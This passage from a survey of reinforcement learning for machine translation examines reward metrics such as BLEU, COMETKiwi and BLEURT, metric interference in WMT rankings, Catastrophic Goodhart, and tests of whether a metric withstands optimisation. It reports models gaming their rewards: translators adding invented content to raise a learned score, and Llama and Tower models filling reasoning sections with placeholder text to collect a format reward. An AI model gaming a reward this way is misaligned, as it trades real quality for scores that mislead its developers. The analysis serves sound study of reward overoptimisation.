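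Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 while smoothed BLEU had fallen by at least 3%. They judged 25 of them better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. In one, "modern scientific breakthroughs" had become "latest scientific breakthroughs", which is closer to the reference's "recent scientific achievements". The sample contains only large BLEURT gains, so it doesn't represent the typical change. They also found that rare words sometimes affect BLEURT scores oddly. In an example they constructed, changing only a basketball player's surname shifted the score considerably.

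All four models translated into English, where Yan and colleagues also found no collapse under BLEURT. The milder outcome may therefore depend on the target language as much as on the method.

### BLEU, COMETKiwi and their sum

*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with more recent language models. It trained the base versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO, without a KL penalty, for one pass over 13,130 examples of translation between English and Chinese. The model wrote some reasoning and then a translation. An output in the wrong format received a reward of −3, and one in the right format received 1 plus a score for the translation. This score was BLEU in the first version, COMETKiwi in the second, and their sum in the third, with both metrics on a scale from 0 to 1.

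The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. XCOMET is a learned metric that compares the translation with a reference. It was not used as a reward, but it comes from the same family of metrics as COMETKiwi.

| Reward | English-Chinese: BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | Chinese-English: BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
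| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| Sum of both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |

The models trained on BLEU and on COMETKiwi began with the same weights and the same sentences, but ended 17 BLEU points apart on English-Chinese. In that direction, BLEU training raised BLEU by nine points and barely changed the learned metrics. On Chinese-English, it lowered both learned metrics below the untrained model's scores. COMETKiwi training lowered BLEU in both directions.

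According to Feng and colleagues, the BLEU-trained model translates literally and may lose nuance, while the COMETKiwi-trained model keeps the meaning but often departs from the reference's wording. The model trained on the sum falls between the two. They support this with example translations, and it also follows from the metrics, since only BLEU depends on the reference's wording.

More surprisingly, training on the sum led to a higher BLEU score than training on BLEU alone, by 0.4 to 2.6 points across both translation directions and both model sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model also kept 70% to 75% of the COMETKiwi gain that training on COMETKiwi alone produced. The likely reason for the higher BLEU score is that BLEU often ranks samples by accidental matches, and COMETKiwi adds information about which samples are good translations. Good translations should match the references more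 often on new sentences.

Three invented samples for one sentence show how the sum can choose differently from either part:

| Sample | BLEU | COMETKiwi | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the reference's wording, with one serious error | 0.45 | 0.62 | 1.07 |
| Accurate, in very different words | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Accurate, in similar words | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.18 |

BLEU alone ranks the translation with the error first, COMETKiwi alone ranks the free translation first, and their sum ranks the third sample first. If the model had produced only the first two samples, the sum would have ranked the one with the error higher, because the two differ more in BLEU than in COMETKiwi. Mixing the metrics therefore works best when the model already produces some translations that do well on both. When it doesn't, a developer who wants to prioritise meaning has to give COMETKiwi more weight.

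On English-Chinese, the model trained on the sum averaged 62.25 over the three metrics, slightly above GPT-4o's 61.86. Two of the three metrics had been its rewards, and no human ratings support the comparison, so the scores don't show that it translates as well as GPT-4o.

The written reasoning contributed little. A reward-trained model that translated directly scored 69.62 on COMETKiwi for English-Chinese, compared with 69.43 for one that reasoned first and 67.25 for one given supervised training on the same data. Models from the Llama and Tower families often filled the reasoning section with placeholder text, which was enough to earn the format reward. A KL penalty kept Qwen's responses shorter without reducing the gain in COMETKiwi.

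### A reward model that changes between rounds

In the COMETKiwi runs, the reward was a fixed network. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead alternated between training a reward model and training the translator, much as AREL did for visual stories. In each round, a 72-billion-parameter network learned to score strong translations, such as human references or a better model's outputs, above the current translator's. The translator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model, then trained with GRPO to raise its score from this network.

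Li and colleagues call this the qualitative reward. In a second version, they added a quantitative reward, for which the same network also learned to predict a translation's BLEU score. Once trained, the network needs no reference to make this prediction. Its predictions were rough, with an average error of 0.19 on a scale where a perfect match scores 1.

Both versions trained only on English and Chinese. The German columns show what happened to a language that was not in the training data.

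| Training | English-Chinese: BLEU | COMETKiwi | English-German: BLEU | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.50 | 65.41 | 27.23 | 71.53 |
| Supervised | 38.77 | 71.39 | 22.16 | 67.88 |
| Qualitative reward, round 1 | 33.34 | 69.64 | 25.15 | 71.48 |
| Round 2 | 31.74 | 70.83 | 24.71 | 70.93 |
| Round 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 | 23.96 | 69.81 |
| Both rewards, round 1 | 34.76 | 69.12 | 26.44 | 71.50 |
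| Round 2 | 38.62 | 69.72 | 25.70 | 69.93 |
| Round 3 | 39.39 | 72.60 | 25.25 | 68.74 |

With the qualitative reward alone, English-Chinese BLEU rose in the first round, then fell to 30.14, below its starting value, while COMETKiwi rose in every round. Adding predicted BLEU to the reward reversed the decline, and BLEU reached 39.39. The pattern was the same for Chinese-English, where BLEU fell from 28.32 to 26.73 over the three rounds with the qualitative reward alone and rose from 29.52 to 33.42 with both rewards.

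The final COMETKiwi score was also higher with both rewards than with the qualitative reward alone, by 0.7 points on English-Chinese and 0.3 on Chinese-English. Neither version used COMETKiwi as a reward, so this is better evidence for mixing rewards than Feng and colleagues' COMETKiwi scores. Li and colleagues suggest that a preference for strong translations leaves the model too many directions to explore, and that BLEU narrows them by keeping the wording close to the reference. They did not have people rate these translations.

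### Languages outside the training data

The advantage of mixing rewards only partly held for German. BLEU and COMETKiwi scores both fell over the rounds under either reward. After three rounds, the model trained with both rewards had a higher BLEU score (25.25 against 23.96) but a lower COMETKiwi score (68.74 against 69.81). Supervised training lowered both scores more, BLEU by five points and COMETKiwi by nearly four. The order was the same for German-English, but the losses were smaller.

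Feng and colleagues obtained more encouraging results when they tested their English-Chinese models on Japanese:

| Model, English-Japanese | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 18.91 | 64.79 | 63.74 |
| BLEU reward | 14.94 | 63.33 | 60.65 |
| COMETKiwi reward | 14.12 | 72.00 | 71.95 |
| Sum of both | 20.27 | 69.27 | 68.49 |

The model trained on BLEU scored below the instruction-tuned model on all three metrics, including BLEU. Learning to match Chinese and English references apparently didn't help it match Japanese ones. The model trained on the sum beat the instruction-tuned model on all three metrics.

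These results don't contradict the losses on German. Li and colleagues compared their translator with its own starting point, while the table above compares models trained from base models with a different model that was instruction-tuned. The table doesn't show how well the base model translated into Japanese before reward training. The paper also reports two German directions, but gives the mixed-reward model the same COMETKiwi and XCOMET scores in both directions, which is probably a copying error.

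### Missing and invented content

Li and colleagues wanted to translate colloquial Chinese video subtitles into English. In their first attempt to train with a reward model, they trained it to prefer GPT-4o's translations to Qwen's, and it distinguished the two 99.5% of the time. When they used it as a fixed reward, the score kept rising, but the translator began to add content that was not in the source and ended up worse than a model with supervised training. Neither BLEU nor a length check would easily reveal this failure.

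The translations were not clearly abnormal in length, so the length rule that He and colleagues used against invented whisky rules might not have caught these additions. The reward model's accuracy did not indicate a problem either. The reward model had learned only to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of the original Qwen model, and the translator soon produced text unlike either model's.

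Retraining the reward model between rounds helped. GPT-4o rated the translations from 1 to 4:

| Training, subtitles | Accuracy | Completeness | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.52 | 3.40 | 64.03 |
| Supervised | 2.97 | 3.74 | 65.89 |
| Qualitative reward, round 2 | 3.28 | 3.86 | 66.27 |
| Qualitative reward, round 3 | 3.06 | 3.82 | 66.49 |

The higher completeness rating means the translator left out less of the source, which agrees with the small gain in coverage under BLEURT. In the third round, COMETKiwi rose while the accuracy rating fell, so anyone choosing by COMETKiwi score would have chosen the less accurate model. Three volunteers also rated translations, and their average scores were close to GPT-4o's. That supports using GPT-4o as a judge here, although GPT-4o also wrote the translations that the reward model had learned to prefer.

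BLEU handles omissions crudely because its brevity penalty depends only on length. If a translation has 24 words and its reference has 26, the penalty lowers the score by 8%, whether the missing words are a polite phrase or "did not". A learned metric can treat the two cases differently, which may explain why coverage was the only quality that improved for all three languages under BLEURT. There is little evidence on whether any reward made the translations longer or shorter, since the response lengths that Feng and colleagues tracked include the reasoning.

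### Rewards without references

*SSR-Zero* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reused the training sentences of Feng and colleagues without their translations. The model rated its own outputs from 0 to 100 and was told to give zero to irrelevant additions, the wrong language or several translations at once. This instruction serves the same purpose as the rule that He and colleagues added to their reward. A version that also used COMET, which needs a reference, did best. The main results use only COMETKiwi and XCOMET, so they don't show how literal the translations became.

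*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) applied a reference-free reward to NLLB-200, a family of dedicated translation models much smaller than recent chat models. Versions with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters were trained to translate from English into 13 languages, using about 1,000 English sentences per language. The reward was the average of the COMETKiwi score and the similarity between the LaBSE embeddings of the source and the translation. LaBSE is a network that gives sentences with the same meaning similar embeddings in different languages, and it was included to penalise fluent translations that stray from the source.

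Scores on the character-based metric chrF++ rose for all 13 languages at both model sizes, though the larger model's gain ranged from 0.12 points for Yoruba to 5.03 for Traditional Chinese. Three passes of supervised training on human translations of the same sentences gave the smaller model a larger gain in 10 of the languages.

BLEU rose for every language with the larger model and fell by at most 0.34 points with the smaller one. By contrast, Qwen's BLEU fell sharply when it was trained on COMETKiwi alone. Adding LaBSE may explain the difference, but so may the gentler training, which froze the original weights and adjusted only small added matrices. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues did not train on either score alone, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Freezing the weights probably also helped protect other languages. Scores for French, Hindi and Russian, which the models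 had not trained on, never fell by more than 0.16 points.

The paper's statistics don't support its conclusion that gains were largest where the model was weakest. Languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more when Traditional Chinese was excluded (rank correlation +0.67), and there was no clear relationship when it was included.

For Tibetan, part of the reward was a poor measure of translation quality. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues scored sets of six translations that ranged from a human reference to nonsense. The strength of the correlation between the score and the true order was 0.89 for LaBSE but only 0.12 for COMETKiwi, so half of the reward for Tibetan was close to noise. Without early stopping, chrF++ for Tibetan fell from over 20 to below 2 in a longer run of 10,000 steps.

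They attribute this collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Late in training, all 12 samples for a sentence received nearly the same reward. The algorithm adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by a number close to zero, but this is too little to help. If the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.001, the updates are still 91% of their usual size, although the reward differences behind them may be meaningless.

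Speakers of four of the languages compared translations from the smaller model before and after reward training, without knowing which was which. One person per language judged about 50 sentences.

| Language | Change in chrF++ | Change in BLEU | Preferred the trained model | Preferred the original | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | +3.94 | +8.12 | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| Bengali | +1.98 | +1.64 | 20% | 31% | 49% |
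| Turkish | +0.91 | +0.81 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Polish | +0.41 | −0.20 | 35% | 41% | 24% |

Only the Traditional Chinese speaker clearly preferred the trained model. NLLB-200 is known to mix Simplified characters into Traditional Chinese, so this preference may partly reflect corrected script rather than better word choice. ChrF++, BLEU and COMET all rose for Bengali, but the Bengali speaker preferred the original translation somewhat more often.

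## How to test whether a metric withstands optimisation

Correlation with human ratings, the usual test of a metric, poorly predicted how METEOR and BLEURT behaved as rewards, and a simple model of selection shows why.

### What a correlation leaves out

Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and the score has a correlation of 0.7 with quality. A model writes $n$ outputs and the metric picks the one with the highest score. Let $m_n$ be the expected largest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The average gains, each in standard deviations, are then

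$$\text{gain on the metric} = m_n, \qquad \text{gain in quality} = 0.7\, m_n.$$

For 16 samples, $m_n$ is 1.77, so the output gains 1.77 standard deviations on the metric and 1.24 in quality. The metric overstates the improvement, but under this model taking more samples always improves quality.

A flawed metric might score one output in 1,000 at six standard deviations above average when its quality is two standard deviations below. Such an output would get the highest score whenever it was among the samples.

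| Samples | Gain in quality without the flaw | Chance of meeting the flaw | Gain in quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.24 | 1.6% | 1.18 |
| 100 | 1.76 | 9.5% | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 63% | −0.43 |
| 10,000 | 2.70 | over 99.99% | −2.00 |

The flaw lowers the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.67, and a test set of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no flawed output. A second metric with a correlation of 0.60 but no flaw would do worse with 16 samples (a gain of 1.06 against 1.18) and better with 100 (1.50 against 1.40). Which metric is better therefore depends on how strongly it is optimised, which a correlation doesn't measure.

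### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

A KL penalty should help, since it makes rare outputs expensive to favour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail when the metric's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{ax}\, P(\text{error} > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0.$$

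A tail that shrinks like $x^{-3}$ is heavy, while normal and exponential tails are light. If errors in the metric make the reward heavy-tailed under the starting model, with a finite average, then some policy can reach any target reward while staying within any limit above zero on its KL divergence from that model. If quality is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence close to zero can't be noticeably better than the starting model. The reward can therefore grow without bound while quality barely improves. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people aim for it.

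The proof works by raising the probability of outputs that score above some high threshold $t$ to about $1/t$, which adds at least about one point to the average reward. If the chance of exceeding $t$ was originally $t^{-3}$, the resulting KL divergence is 0.08 at a threshold of 100, 0.013 at 1,000 and 0.00003 at a million. With an exponential tail of $e^{-t}$, the divergence stays close to 1 however high the threshold.

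This result doesn't assume that error and quality are independent. However, it proves only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. It also doesn't apply to a metric with a fixed maximum, such as METEOR, because a bounded reward rules out infinite errors. Smaller errors can still be harmful, and METEOR training ruined the storytelling model.

Kwa and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. If error and quality are independent and light-tailed, scores have a continuous distribution, and quality has no upper limit, then the quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Independence is the doubtful assumption. In one of their examples, the metric makes random errors only on mediocre outputs, those within one standard deviation of average quality. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest scores go to overrated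 mediocre outputs. As selection strengthens, the score keeps rising but quality levels off. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of quality as the average, but by direct calculation it is one standard deviation above the average.

To look for heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B. The scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but the best one was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35. That policy would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The scores for random tokens were less clear but also compatible with light tails. If these models are typical, heavy tails don't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in those experiments the errors depended on quality, so that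 the texts with the largest errors also tended to be worse.

### Five tests

Neither a correlation nor a KL penalty guarantees that a metric will withstand optimisation, so developers have to examine what happens when they optimise a generator against it. Each of the usual tests misses some failures.

| Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| A matrix: train or select with each metric, then score the results with all of them | Faults that all the metrics overlook |
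| A curve of reward and human quality against distance from the starting model | A decline beyond the last point measured |
| A held-out metric | Faults that it shares with the reward |
| Diversity and length checks | Errors in varied text of normal length |
| A blind human comparison | Rare errors, and errors that raters don't recognise |

### A matrix built without training

Wang and colleagues made such a matrix for storytelling by training one model per metric. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, made one for translation without training any models. They sampled 128 translations of each source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, in 14 language pairs, and used each metric separately to select one. They used minimum Bayes risk decoding for metrics that need a reference, and took the sample with the best score for quality-estimation metrics.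 The table shows part of the matrix. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Metric used to select | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 77.3 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 76.6 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 76.6 | 18.5 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 82.3 | 21.0 |
| BLEU | 1.61 | 82.2 | 77.3 | 27.1 |

In each column, the translations selected by that column's metric score best. Selecting with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL also improved the other's score but lowered BLEU by about eight points. The matrix alone doesn't show whether the translations improved with different wording or whether the two learned metrics miss the same errors.

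Kovacs and colleagues had raters mark errors in translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs. Choosing translations with a single learned metric generally gave results no better than greedy decoding. In four cases, including MetricX on Chinese-English, the chosen translations were significantly worse, even though other learned metrics had scored them significantly higher than the greedy translations.

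In one Chinese source sentence, a seller says that an order hasn't gone out yet and can ship in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. A developer who used either metric to check the other would have missed the error.

Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations selected this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came from fluency, which recent models already have, so the loss of accuracy now outweighs them. Only one person rated each translation, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

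### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when outputs are evaluated with a metric that helped produce them, or a closely related one. Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished outputs, as in best-of-n selection or minimum Bayes risk decoding. It is indirect when the metric has influenced the model's weights through data filtering, preference pairs or reward training. Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to distort scores more.

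A related metric is biased too, because selection favours outputs that the first metric overrates, and a metric with similar training data and architecture tends to overrate the same ones. If two metrics each have a correlation of 0.7 with quality, and one is used to pick the best of 16 samples, quality rises by 1.24 standard deviations, as before. If the metrics' errors are independent, the other, held-out metric rises by 0.87, as it should for an improvement of that size. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it rises by 1.59, which would normally indicate an improvement of 2.27 standard deviations, almost twice the real one.

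Pombal and colleagues measured indirect interference by training small Gemma models on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They chose the examples at random or with one of three quality-estimation metrics. On English-Chinese, the model that scored highest on each metric was the one trained on the examples that metric had selected. BLEU was 21.7 with random selection and between 23.1 and 26.2 with the three filters, so filtering probably helped, but the three metrics' scores don't show which filter was best.

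One test of direct interference used minimum Bayes risk decoding to select among 20 translations from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model. Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 and the COMETKiwi score from 81.2 to 82.0, but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2.

Pombal and colleagues also compared the scores of individual translations. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with its 70-billion-parameter version, without using a metric to select translations, COMET and the character-based metric chrF moved in the same direction for over 70% of translations. When they selected translations with COMET, this share was about 63%, and for about a third of translations COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. If no metric had been used for selection, a gap of that size between two systems would suggest that people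 prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET, but less. In a separate comparison, COMET scores also rose relative to human ratings.

### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MINTADJUST, which estimates the score COMET would have given a translation without interference. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, learns to predict COMET scores from four other metrics, using translations from a system that did not use metrics. It then predicts COMET scores for the system suspected of interference, and its predictions replace the inflated scores. The method needs no human ratings, but the other metrics may also be inflated.

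One test used a version of Tower that had used COMET to select its entries for a 2024 translation contest. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. The table shows how well each metric matched people's rankings of pairs of systems that included Tower, taking confidence into account. A perfect match scores 1.

| Metric | All pairs | Pairs with strong systems |
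|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction made almost no difference over all pairs and a small difference among strong systems. Switching to one of the held-out metrics would have been slightly worse than keeping COMET. A variant of MINTADJUST that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866 over all pairs. But it was the best of 18 settings on the same test data, so its advantage would probably shrink on new data.

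### How WMT treated systems tuned on metrics

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the yearly contest that supplied these data. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) released automatic scores for the 2025 contest in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. They warned that the scores might be biased towards systems that select outputs with quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding. The official ranking would come from human evaluation.

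The automatic ranking in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) placed the system Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every language pair but one. The ranking combined five metrics: two language-model judges, two learned metrics that compare a translation with a reference, and one quality-estimation metric. The system's developers had trained it with GRPO on XCOMET-XXL and on the verdicts of a language-model judge. The five metrics included a smaller version of XCOMET, and both judges used a prompt similar to that of the judge used in training.

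People ranked it lower. The table ranks the human translation along with the systems, and a range means the system did not differ significantly from its neighbours.

| Language pair | Automatic rank | Human rank | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human score | Best system's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English-Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English-Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
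| English-Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The system was still the best in 10 language pairs among those that met the contest's restrictions on models. Competing systems differ in far more than their rewards, so the contest can't prove that training on metrics caused the gap. But other systems also fell in the human ranking, and at least some of them had used metrics for training or selection.

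An ensemble of metrics can rank systems badly, as it did for Egyptian Arabic. Human raters scored the four systems with the best automatic ranks below 4 out of 100, but gave 77 to GPT-4.1, whose automatic rank was much worse. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that quality-estimation metrics would probably fail to detect.

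The 2025 organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation, so human raters might never have seen a good system that the metrics underrated. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced human evaluation of all systems for 2026, without preselection by metrics. The contest page (WMT, 2026) allows exceptions for very weak outliers but rules out a preliminary ranking based on metrics.

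WMT (2026) separately describes a parallel contest for metrics, which uses the same data as the translation contest and still ranks metrics by their correlation with human scores. If the data includes output from systems trained on metrics, the correlation will partly reflect how the metrics perform after optimisation.

### When an ensemble helps

Averaging several metrics helps more when their errors are less correlated. If four metrics each have a correlation of 0.7 with quality and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.89 with quality. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the average has a correlation of only 0.73 with quality.

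An ensemble can also neutralise a flaw that affects only one metric. Suppose one of the four scores a bad output six standard deviations above average, while the other three correctly score it 1.4 below. Its average score is 0.45, lower than the 1.4 or so that the best of 16 ordinary outputs would typically get. If all four metrics share the flaw, averaging does not remove it.

Kovacs and colleagues tested this with human raters. Their ensemble ranked the 128 samples on each metric and picked the one with the best average rank, which prevents a metric with a wide range of scores from dominating. The most successful version mixed learned and word-overlap metrics. Raters found its translations significantly better than greedy ones (p < 0.001), and it was the best method in five of the six language pairs. In the seller example, COMETKiwi and COMET gave the false claim about stock a low score,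 and the ensemble avoided it.

This is good evidence for using ensembles to select outputs, but the experiment didn't involve training a model, and combined rewards have had mixed results in training. Training can also reach outputs that 128 samples would almost never contain. A metric used in the reward is also no longer held out, so a developer who puts every good metric into the ensemble has none left for evaluation.

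### Curves, simple checks and human judges

A best-of-n curve is much cheaper than a training run. The developer draws one pool of $N$ outputs and sorts them by the metric. The output in place $i$ is then the best of a random subset of $n$ with probability

$$\binom{N-i}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

Weighting human ratings by these probabilities gives the expected quality for every $n$ up to $N$. With a pool of 1,000 and subsets of 100, the top output has a weight of 10% and the next one 9%, so people mainly need to rate the highest-scoring outputs. If expected quality falls as $n$ increases over this range, the metric is unlikely to withstand training. A curve that is still rising at $N$ is weaker evidence that the metric will withstand it, because training can make common the outputs that had a one-in-a-million chance at the start. In that case, the developer should extend the curve by having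 people rate outputs from training checkpoints.

Software can easily measure the length, language and variety of outputs at every checkpoint, without a judge that fluent text could mislead. These checks would catch universal translations, loops and output in the wrong language, though software may confuse closely related languages or dialects. They would not catch the seller's missing stock or a wrong year. A check is no longer independent once a developer adds it to the reward, because the model then trains to pass it.

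Human comparisons need enough judgments. For an 80% chance of detecting a real preference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments, without ties, is about

$$\frac{1.96}{(p - 0.5)^2},$$

where $p$ is the share of cases in which people prefer the better system. A preference of 55% takes about 780 judgments, 60% takes about 200 and 70% takes about 50, the number of sentences that Shu and colleagues tested per language. Rare errors are harder still, since 300 outputs have a 74% chance of containing no example of a fault that affects one in 1,000.

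Raters can also be inconsistent, even when they don't know which system wrote a text. In the 2025 contest, the correlation between annotators who scored the same translations was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for English-Chinese. Some Serbian annotators marked every word of a translation as an error because it was in Latin script, and their scores for such segments ranged from 10 to 90.

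### What a claim about a whole family requires

To compare word-overlap metrics with learned metrics as rewards, a researcher must start from the same model and apply equal optimisation pressure with each metric. Equal numbers of training steps don't ensure equal pressure, because metrics differ in scale and in how sparse their signals are. Best-of-$n$ selection comes closest to equal pressure, since choosing the best of the same $n$ samples gives the same KL divergence from the starting model under any metric that produces no ties. For training, the researcher can use the same algorithm with each metric and compare whole curves of human-rated quality against KL divergence.

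People must then judge outputs from both families of metrics. Kovacs and colleagues used one pool of samples for all their metrics, but their raters saw no translations selected with word-overlap metrics alone, so the ratings can't be used to compare the families. Stiennon and colleagues collected human judgments that support a conclusion about ROUGE on Reddit posts, but a claim about word overlap in general would need more metrics and more tasks.

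Metrics in the same family can differ as much as metrics from different families. Yan and colleagues' English-German model collapsed when BLEURT was the reward but not when BERTScore or COMET was, so an experiment with only one of these metrics could have made learned metrics look either dangerous or safe.
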